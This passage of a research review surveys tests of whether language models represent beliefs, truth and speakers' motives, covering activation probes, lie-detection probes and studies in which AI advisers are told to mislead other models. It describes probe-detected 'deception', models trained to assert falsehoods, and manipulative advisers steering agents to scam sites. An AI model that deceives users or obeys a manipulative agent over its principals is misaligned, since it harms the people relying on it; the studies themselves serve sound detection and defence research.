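Here r*ₜ is what the best strategy would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the model earned. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, a player who always played Paper would have no regret. A player who chose at random would win as often as they lost, so their regret would average 1 per round.

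Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time, but its regret was 0.86 per round, close to that of random play. If it had played the winning move against each move it predicted, its regret would have been 0.12. Mixtral, another open model, had a lower regret of 0.54, but a simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

All of these models are old, and their failure has more than one possible cause. Game theory's standard advice against an unknown opponent is to choose the three moves equally often, because no opponent can exploit that strategy. The models may have been repeating this advice instead of using what they had just observed. That would still be a failure to adapt, but would not show that they misunderstood the opponent, whose moves they could predict very well.

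More recent tests address the criticism by having models work with a partner. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two players see the same four words and try to choose the same one without communicating. Each player has a profession. For a nurse and a chef, for example, the words might be "stethoscope", "saucepan", "gloves" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "gloves" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the nurse knows that her partner is a chef but the chef knows nothing about her, they should both choose "saucepan", because the chef has no reason to think of gloves and the nurse must allow for that. If neither knows the other's job, the best choice is a common word that suits anyone, such as "house".

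Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when both players knew each other's jobs, and also when only one player knew the other's. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, made the expected choice in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew. When they failed, the better-informed player usually hadn't allowed for the partner's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on what its partner knew.

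Gemini's success shows that a language model can adapt to what its partner knows. It may have had some advantage, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, and its associations between words and jobs probably shaped which answers seemed natural. There were also only ten scenarios.

De Haan and colleagues offer a more general defence of testing models by their answers. For their purposes, a model that consistently acts as if it has a skill has that skill. On this view, the remedy for a misleading benchmark is to test more varied behaviour. They also think models trained to reason have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that these models have acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds.

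### What a pass or a fail shows

Passing a single false-belief test is weak evidence, because a model may have learned the plot. Claude recognised the plot in the story about Adu's flower and got the answer wrong. Success on many unfamiliar stories is much harder to explain this way. But even perfect predictions would not prove that a model represents another person's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues point out that the model might rely on some other clue that always accompanies them. This would matter in practice only if the clue and the belief did not match, as when an honest seller talks like an advertisement. Researchers can look for the representation in a model's internal activations.

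A model can fail because it lacks some information, because it has the information but does not use it, or because it answers a different question. The reminders in SimpleToM help separate these possibilities. They gave the model nothing about Mary except its own earlier answer, so when a reminder alone corrected the prediction, the model had already worked out what Mary knew. Saxena and colleagues, however, acknowledge that the examples with answers they supplied may have taught their models something new.

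These results show that language models can represent what other people believe, at least for the simple beliefs in these stories. They also suggest that models often fail to use this information unless something prompts them to. The evidence on motives is less favourable. Models can explain why a character in a story lies, but Shrestha and colleagues found that they could not learn a player's motives from experience and apply that knowledge elsewhere. That task is closer to what a buyer has to do with an unfamiliar seller.

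Judging a claim also requires deciding whether to believe it, which none of these tests includes. A model could explain exactly why the seller praises the vacuum cleaner and recommend it anyway, much as Llama 2 could play Scissors after predicting that its opponent would play Rock.

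## Do models represent beliefs, motives and truth internally?

When a model's weights are public, researchers can search its activations for representations of a belief such as Sally's. They have also looked for representations of truth and of what a speaker wants.

### Training and testing a probe

A model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in one layer after another. To build a probe for truth, a researcher gives the model many sentences labelled true or false and records the numbers at one layer, often for the last token, which can carry information from the whole sentence. The probe is usually a simple formula:

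p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe classifies a sentence as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

A large model's activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can score well by fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* by also training probes on randomly shuffled labels. Those probes did no better than chance.

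Shuffling the labels does not rule out a probe that relies on wording. In Kwon's experiment on senders who wanted either praise or criticism, the probe was 100% accurate even at layer 6 when each kind of message had its own distinctive words and the test messages reused them. When the test messages used new phrasings, accuracy at layer 6 fell to 74% and reached 100% only at layer 24. The model apparently needed the extra layers to infer what the sender wanted.

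An accurate probe may also find information that the model ignores. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern can be wrong.

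To find out whether a model uses a pattern in its activations, researchers change the pattern and see what happens to the answer. They can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, or patch it by replacing some activations with those from a different text. If the model uses the pattern, the change should affect the answer in the predicted way, and random changes of the same size should not.

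One of Kwon's own probes failed this test. It correctly classified whether a sender wanted sympathy or a solution 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that used only word counts. But when Kwon steered two models along the probe's direction, some random directions changed their replies more.

### What a character believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested whether a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what the jug contains, and labeled the statement for whether it was true and for whether Noor believed it. They then trained probes for both labels on each attention head (a component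 that moves information from one token to another) in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

Many attention heads carried information about what was in the jug. Most carried none about Noor's belief, but a probe could read it from a group of heads in the middle layers with over 80% accuracy. Some single heads carried enough information for a probe to tell both whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

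The researchers then steered Mistral and a DeepSeek model towards the combination "the character believes this, and it is false". The table shows the percentage of questions about beliefs each model answered correctly.

| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
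| DeepSeek 7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

A model could do better on false-belief questions just by giving the outdated answer more often, so the last column matters most. By that measure, steering made Mistral much better at distinguishing the two versions of a story, but it hardly helped DeepSeek. Random directions had little effect on either model. Steering Mistral only towards "the character believes this" did not help, so the direction had to distinguish the character's belief from the facts.

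Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Probes for the facts of a story were almost perfectly accurate, reaching 95% even in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. A network that small is a poor language model, so surface features of the stories may be enough to predict the facts. Probes for the character's belief were less accurate, at about 80% for Llama 2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. Post-training raised the accuracy of these belief probes by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models.

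The information about beliefs was also fragile. Probes for beliefs became less accurate when the researchers added ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. Even specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer, reduced their accuracy. Probes for the facts stayed around 95% accurate or better. Irrelevant sales talk might similarly disrupt a model's representation of what a seller believes, though these experiments did not test that.

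Steering still raised the share of stories for which Llama 2 13B Chat got both versions right, from 47% to 91%. Bortoletto and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, and added it to the activations as the model wrote.

But steering along a direction that improves answers about beliefs may also change other things. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) used the same kind of steering to raise a small Gemma model's accuracy on these stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also probed its activations for 45 mental activities. Steering increased the activity associated with perceiving and valuing emotions, and reduced the activity associated with questioning. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding produces the improvement. But the emotional activity and the accuracy may have risen together without one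 causing the other, and it is not obvious why Noor's emotions would help anyone work out which milk she thinks is in the jug.

### How a model retrieves a belief

Probing and steering can show that a model has information about a belief and that changing it matters, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced those steps in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to find the answer in four steps:

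1. It gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance, so that Bob is the first character and Carla the second. These markers are present in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the character and container that belong with it. By layers 33 to 38, "coffee" is linked to the second character and the second container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the end of the prompt and looks back for the drink with matching markers. What it retrieves is not yet the word "coffee" but a marker meaning "the second drink".
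4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that marker to look back again and fetch the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a "lookback". They tested the account by patching activations between two stories. The second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the model as it processed the original story, about beer and coffee. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this result, because in those layers the copied activations mean "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

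Some versions of the story state whether one character can see the other. If Carla can watch Bob, she also knows what is in the bottle. The model seems to handle this with another lookback, which starts from the sentence about who can see whom and adds Bob's knowledge to Carla's. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about this part, because stories with only two characters are not enough to determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

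This is a usable representation by the standard set out earlier, because it carries information about a belief and determines the answer. But the researchers studied only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism explains only its correct answers.

The mechanism may have little to do with minds as such. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with two other kinds of outdated record, photographs and Python variables. A photograph of a food truck still shows the old street after the truck moves to another. Similarly, after the command b = a.copy(), b keeps its old value when a program changes an entry in the list a. After b = a, however, the two names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

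The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much each patch changed the answer. A group of heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a record had become outdated, and largely the same heads did this for beliefs, photographs and code. Across all the heads, the effects for beliefs correlated with those for photographs at 0.76 and with those for code at 0.87. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

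The signal transferred between tasks. On questions about beliefs, steering with a direction taken from the photograph stories moved the answer slightly more than one taken from the belief stories. The direction from code had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer was weaker in other cases. For example, on code questions, the direction from beliefs had 36% of the effect of code's own direction.

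A general mechanism can still give a model correct information about beliefs, but a motive is not an outdated record. A seller who knows that the vacuum cleaner is bad has no false belief, and the buyer needs to work out that the seller would have praised it whether or not it was good. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the same heads help models infer desires or intentions, and they expect the heads to matter only where a task involves comparing two states of affairs.

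### Looking for truth

A model could ignore speakers' motives if it could tell directly which claims are true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, conclude from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction in their activations. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

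A probe that tracks truth should also work on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. They may have responded to whether words such as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. When the training data also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

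Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes. They worry more about the labels, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and present in textbooks. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and still get nearly every answer right. Researchers could use disputed claims to tell the properties apart, but they often cannot label those claims with confidence.

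Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. Their probe examines pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues often reached over 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers.

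When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probe's accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, because it had learned to satisfy both terms of its loss by detecting the word "not".

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

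None of this shows that models lack a representation of truth. Several critics have argued that a system trained only to predict words cannot be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. They also point out that accurate beliefs don't help in every environment.

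Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more specific reason in 2025, which Sahin and colleagues summarise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a small model that can separate true from false will predict the next words better. On this account, a model benefits from representing truth when whole documents are either reliable or unreliable, as with an encyclopedia and a hoax site. It would benefit less from text by a seller who is honest about everything except the product on sale, a case that also fits poorly with the idea of truthful personas.

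### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe on a model's activations sometimes indicates the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. Asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, one model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7, while a probe gave a 0.9 probability that "yes" was incorrect. Some researchers have compared such cases to lying, since the model seems to represent the right answer internally but gives a different one.

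*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that this was rarely a good description. In two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, probes were more accurate than direct answers on all three sets of questions tested. For GPT-J, the probes scored 71.0% and the direct answers 50.4% on one set of factual claims, 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 62.5% and 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions.

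The researchers sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do well on different questions. The researchers reserve "deception", which they put in quotation marks, for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right. These cases were common only for the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Most of the other disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity.

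Averaging the probabilities from the probe and from the model's answers raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so each contained some information the other lacked. The comparison also favoured the probes, which had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

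A probe that outperforms a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the truth when it answers incorrectly. The evidence is stronger for the models in *Knowingly Wrong*, because their developers deliberately trained them to assert falsehoods. Liu and colleagues also expect that the relationship between what models represent and what they write may be more complex in later models.

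### Truth according to whom?

Suppose a vacuum cleaner is bad, but an enthusiast sincerely says it is good, and a seller who knows it is bad says the same. A direction in a model's activations that encoded truth would give both claims a low score. One that encoded the speaker's belief would give the enthusiast's claim a high score and the seller's a low one. One that encoded common opinion would score both claims according to the vacuum cleaner's reputation.

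The statements Levinstein and Herrmann used have no speaker and are mostly uncontroversial, so they cannot separate these possibilities. The stories about Noor do separate a character's belief from the facts, but she never asserts anything, so they contain no sincere or insincere claims. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character knows will remain hard for methods that don't use labels.

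*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that this is a practical problem. Researchers replayed pre-written conversations to a Gemma model and tracked a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. In one conversation, the model is scripted to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claim to be a god. The direction remained fairly stable for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that non-factual answers scored as more factual than correct ones. The same happened in a conversation about consciousness, although the right answers there are less clear.

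The model may have been representing what its character would say, or what the conversation had treated as established. In either case, the direction did not consistently track truth. A probe that works well on general knowledge could fail in the same way after a long sales pitch, when a buyer would most want to know whether the model had accepted the seller's claims. However, the researchers used role-play, and a model may treat a seller's words in its prompt differently from words attributed to itself.

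### Looking for motives

Kwon's experiments on what a sender wants come closest to a probe for motives. Kwon published them in July 2026 and at the time knew of no earlier work that had treated a sender's goal as a direction in a model's activations and tested whether that direction affects behaviour.

Some senders did not state whether they wanted praise or criticism, so a probe might have detected the warmth of their messages instead. For example, a birthday present for a mother sounds warmer than an item for a portfolio. Kwon therefore trained a probe on warm messages from senders who wanted praise and senders who wanted criticism, then tested it on neutral messages. It was right 83% of the time for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters but only 63% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The probe had found something other than warmth, but in Llama it did not transfer well to neutral messages.

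The experiments also show that a model can have information in one layer before that information affects its reply. In the smaller Qwen model, the probe identified a stated wish perfectly at layer 24, but steering at that layer only increased how often the model respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. But steering two Qwen models towards recognition also made them withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. The share of those people who received any feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other.

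The senders in Kwon's study had no reason to mislead anyone. None of these studies trained a probe to detect whether a speaker gains from being believed or intends to deceive, or whether a source is credible. The closest results on sources come from artificial settings. Andreas's probe identified the type of author in an invented encyclopedia. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not recover which source had introduced an alias, even though the sources' past reliability had affected what the model learned.

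This gap matters more to the argument from motives than any of the results on belief or truth. Evidence that models can track where Carla thinks the coffee is does not refute the claim that they have no usable picture of speakers' motives, and the lack of a probe for motives does not support it. As Liu and colleagues note, a model may use information that a particular probe fails to find, and changes in its judgements can show that it uses a motive even if nobody knows where the motive is represented.

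For a direct test, researchers would train a probe to detect whether the person recommending the vacuum cleaner earns a commission, using prompts whose wording varies independently of the incentive. They would then steer the model along the probe's direction and measure its confidence that the vacuum cleaner is good. If the direction represents the incentive and the model uses it to judge claims, steering towards "this speaker earns a commission" should make the model less confident when it has only the seller's word, and should have much less effect when it also has independent test results.

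## Do models discount claims from speakers who stand to gain?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's opinion of a product changes with what the person recommending it stands to gain, and ran two related experiments. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old.

### Advice and spied answers

A vigilant listener should usually trust a remark less if the speaker made it to influence the listener. Wu and colleagues tested this by adapting the spying game described earlier. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. Player 1 sees an easy version of each picture, and Player 2 sees a harder one with the same answer. After guessing, Player 2 sees either Player 1's advice or Player 1's real answer and can then change the guess. In the cooperative version, both players earn a dollar whenever either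 of them is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earns anything, so Player 1 has a reason to mislead.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. People see each picture for only two seconds, which leaves them unsure of their answers. A time limit would not make a model unsure, so the researchers cluttered and rotated the pictures instead. The models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, which left plenty of room for Player 1 to influence them.

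Both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further in the cooperative game than in the competitive one. The payoffs affected the models more than they affect people. But the models also relied more on others' answers overall when they reasoned step by step. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers, whereas the models reasoning step by step moved more than 60% of the way in three of four conditions.

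The instructions told Player 2 that spying always reveals the real guess and that advice "does not have to be honest", so a model could trust advice less without considering what Player 1 wanted. The effect of the payoffs is better evidence that the models considered motives, because the prompt stated only who would earn what, and the models had to infer that a competitor had more reason to mislead them.

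### Sixteen combinations of speaker and incentive

Wu and colleagues also gave models the credit-card, house and medicine scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. Each scenario combines four speakers with four incentives. In the medical one, a doctor diagnoses a serious fungal infection and prescribes a new drug. The doctor is a stranger found online, someone the patient had heard recommended, a friend or the patient's mother. The drug's manufacturer has given the doctor nothing, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model rates how good the drug is likely to be compared with other treatments. In separate conversations, it rates how much each doctor cares about the patient and how attractive each payment would be.

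As in the human experiments, the researchers fed these ratings of trust and incentives into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the product ratings. The table also shows how closely the product ratings matched people's.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
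| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that these data contradict the worry that the way developers train models keeps them from being vigilant. The results do count against the claim that models cannot use motives at all, since GPT-4o's opinion of the same credit card depended on who recommended it and what they earned, roughly as a careful listener's would.

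The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the other large models. DeepSeek-R1's low figure is the average of a correlation of 0.793 when the prompt put the model in the buyer's place and −0.141 when a user described the same situation and asked for the model's opinion. The correlations for o1 and o3-mini were also about 0.1 lower when they were advising a user, which is the role assistants usually play.

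Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as completely insensitive to trustworthiness and incentives when it assisted a user. That seems too strong, since its opinions still correlated with people's at 0.445. Its ratings of the speakers may have been part of the problem. When the researchers fed those ratings into the rational model, the predictions correlated with people's judgements at only 0.160.

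High correlations in this test do not show that a model reasons about why speakers say things. In the experiments with people, a simple rule that subtracts incentive from benevolence did just as well except when speaker and listener shared the payoff, and Wu and colleagues did not include that case. GPT-4o may therefore have learned only that paid recommendations deserve less weight. The circle game is some evidence that it had learned more, because it trusted Player 1 more in that game when both players stood to gain.

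The format also made it obvious which factors were being tested. Each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, and the questions all concerned the same credit card and differed only in which friend was speaking and how large the bonus was.

### Sponsored videos

Wu and colleagues tested models on real advertisements, which contain much more than a speaker and a sum of money. They took 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos and had GPT-4o remove the brand names, so that models could not rely on information about the products from their training data. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each video's title, the channel's name and description, and the transcript of the sponsored segment. The models rated the product's quality, how much the channel cared about its viewers, and how good the sponsorship deal was for the channel.

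The product ratings barely correlated with the rational model's predictions, with correlations from −0.011 to 0.190 across 12 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers then asked the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". Correlations rose in all 12 cases, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. At the highest correlation, 0.312, the predictions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Two other reminders, one about possible bias and one about what the speaker was trying to achieve, generally helped GPT-4o less.

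Wu and colleagues suspect that other details in the adverts distract language models from the speaker's motives. With the reminder, the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were effectively zero. But shorter adverts may differ from longer ones in other ways, such as what they sell.

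### What a low correlation means

As in the human experiments, these correlations measure whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another, not whether they are right. A model with absurd opinions about every channel could score close to 1 if its product ratings followed from them, while one that judged a vacuum cleaner correctly from the technical details in the advert could score close to 0. The video results therefore suggest that models made little use of their opinions about the channels, but they don't show that the adverts misled the models.

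A low correlation could even reflect good judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out, may have influenced the models' responses. For example, someone who repairs vacuum cleaners may be worth listening to about filters even if they are paid to mention them.

Another possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues do not raise, is that the speakers' motives varied too little. The credit-card scenario varied both the speaker and the bonus widely, but every YouTube channel is a stranger with a paid sponsorship. Correlations shrink when the thing that is supposed to explain the differences hardly varies. If the scatter around the predictions stays the same, the standard formula is:

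r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation in the varied sample, r′ is the correlation in the narrow one, and k is the spread of the predictions in the narrow sample divided by their spread in the varied one. If r is 0.9, r′ is 0.46 when k is 0.25 and 0.20 when k is 0.1. Lack of variation would explain the whole drop only if the predictions varied about a tenth as much in the narrow sample, so it is probably just part of the explanation.

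Six of the 24 correlations for short and long transcripts are zero to about 15 decimal places, which real ratings would almost never produce by chance. This points to a lack of variation. Such correlations could occur if the fitted rational model gave every advert practically the same prediction, leaving no variation for the language model's ratings to correlate with.

The reminder improved the correlations without changing the adverts, which suggests that the models had been overlooking something. However, the researchers added it to the questions about trust and incentives as well as the one about quality, so it could have made a model's three answers more consistent without making any of them more accurate.

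Comparing the same product with and without a sign of payment avoids some of these problems. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how labels on product listings affect the choices of AI shopping agents. A "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to choose it. The "Sponsored" tag therefore changed what the agents did, not just what they said about the seller. However, the agents may simply have learned to avoid the word "sponsored". The experiment also does not show whether avoiding it led to better purchases, because shopping has no single right answer.

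### Vigilance towards teachers

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the design of Wu and colleagues to language teaching. Tutors who recommend translations to a student differ in what they stand to gain and in whether they care about long-term understanding or immediate results. The paper reports that prompting a model to reason about the tutor's aims raised its correlation with a rational model to 0.937. On real teaching material, the reported correlations were 0.287 to 0.345.

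These results are not independent evidence for the earlier findings, and the paper's claimed improvement has no trustworthy baseline. All 30 correlations that the paper gives for ten models without the special prompt match those of Wu and colleagues to three decimal places, as do the 16 baseline correlations for real teaching material. New tasks about translation would not produce exactly the same numbers as tasks about credit cards and YouTube adverts.

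Its idea of vigilance is also questionable. In one task, a student sees either a teacher's deliberate correction or a translation the teacher revealed by accident. Their method makes the student respond less to the correction than to the accidental translation, which Chen and colleagues treat as ideal. But a teacher who corrects a student usually wants the student to get it right, and under the rational model, deliberate advice from a benevolent speaker should often count for more.

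### Advisers who want the model to fail

Consistency matters less in a test where every choice is right or wrong. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) gave advice to models playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a goal. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one against the wrong wall can make the puzzle unsolvable.

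One language model played a puzzle while another advised it. The adviser received the solution from a planning program, so it did not need to be good at the puzzle. It was told either to help the player or to trick it into failing. A harmful adviser might suggest pushing the red box "snugly under the top wall" to make room near a goal. In a third condition, the adviser was harmful and the player's prompt included a warning that the advice could be "helpful or manipulative".

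A model gained a point for solving a puzzle despite harmful advice or because of helpful advice, and lost one for failing despite helpful advice or because of harmful advice. The vigilance score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the average over all trials in which the advice could have made a visible difference.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
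| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |

Skill at the puzzle did not protect a model from bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast could both solve almost every puzzle alone, but judging by their scores with an unannounced harmful adviser, GPT-5 still solved about 88% of them and Grok only about 24%. Robinson and colleagues found no significant relationship between skill and vigilance, although a study of five models could easily miss a moderate one. GPT-5's high score may also have a simple explanation, since it needed no help and would have scored even higher by ignoring all advice.

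Models used more reasoning tokens than usual when they solved a puzzle despite a harmful adviser. When they had such an adviser and failed a puzzle that they could solve alone, they generally used fewer. In those cases, they may have followed the adviser's plan instead of working out their own.

An October 2026 rewrite of the paper tests six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks people might actually delegate. The models had to find a safe download among scam websites, choose which of several code changes to add to a program, or pick the best of several second-hand offers. In one example, a 1969 Camaro costs about half as much as similar cars. The harmful adviser presents this as a saving, while the helpful one warns that the price is suspiciously low.

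Harmful advice lowered the models' average success from 71% to 31%, and helpful advice raised it to 91%. On the second-hand offers, harmful advice lowered success from 68% to 22%, slightly worse than picking one of the four at random. A single model's results could vary greatly between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 70% to 60% on the code changes but from 75% to zero on the websites.

When asked, the models could usually tell good options from bad ones. On average, they rated the actions that harmful advisers wanted at −0.47 and those that helpful advisers wanted at +0.54, and all six models distinguished the two. Robinson and colleagues therefore doubt that an inability to evaluate consequences explains why the models were misled by bad advice. As in SimpleToM, the models had the relevant information but often failed to use it.

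Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a prompt that warned about manipulation. The other was a "vigilance harness", an outer program that tracks the adviser and uses the model's value estimates to decide how much to rely on the advice. The last column below assumes that half of all advisers are harmful.

| Condition | Success with harmful adviser | Success with helpful adviser | Average |
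|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Adviser, no protection | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Adviser and warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Adviser and harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |

The harness protected models much better than the warning did, but both remedies also made models benefit less from good advice. With the harness, models did about as well as they would have with no adviser. They had mostly learned to do without advice, which is safer than being gullible but is not the same as telling good advisers from bad ones. The warning was little better in this respect, because models lost most of what they gained against harmful advisers by doing worse with helpful ones.

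The harness worked best when the researchers set its threshold to the model's own success rate without advice. At a much lower threshold of 0.2, success with a harmful adviser fell to 1.4%, far below the rate with no protection. In a new set of Sokoban tests, where the models judged bad moves less accurately, the simple warning protected them better than the harness did.

### Lowering trust after a bad experience

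A buyer who learns that a seller lied about one machine should be more careful about the next. The Sokoban adviser spoke several times during each game, so the players had chances to notice that it was misleading them. Success rates alone do not show whether their trust fell as they played, and neither does the harness, because it keeps the record for the model.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured changes in trust by making models pay to check a teammate. In a series of escape-room games, four agents need a four-part password, and each knows only one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part or propose a full password. A wrong password kills the agent that proposes it, but if nobody proposes one, the game eliminates an agent at random. One model controlled three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared each model with a version of itself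 that remembered nothing from earlier games.

When the scripted teammate was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice, Claude Opus's checks rose again to 2.5 per game. So capable models of this generation did come to trust a previously reliable partner less after it made mistakes.

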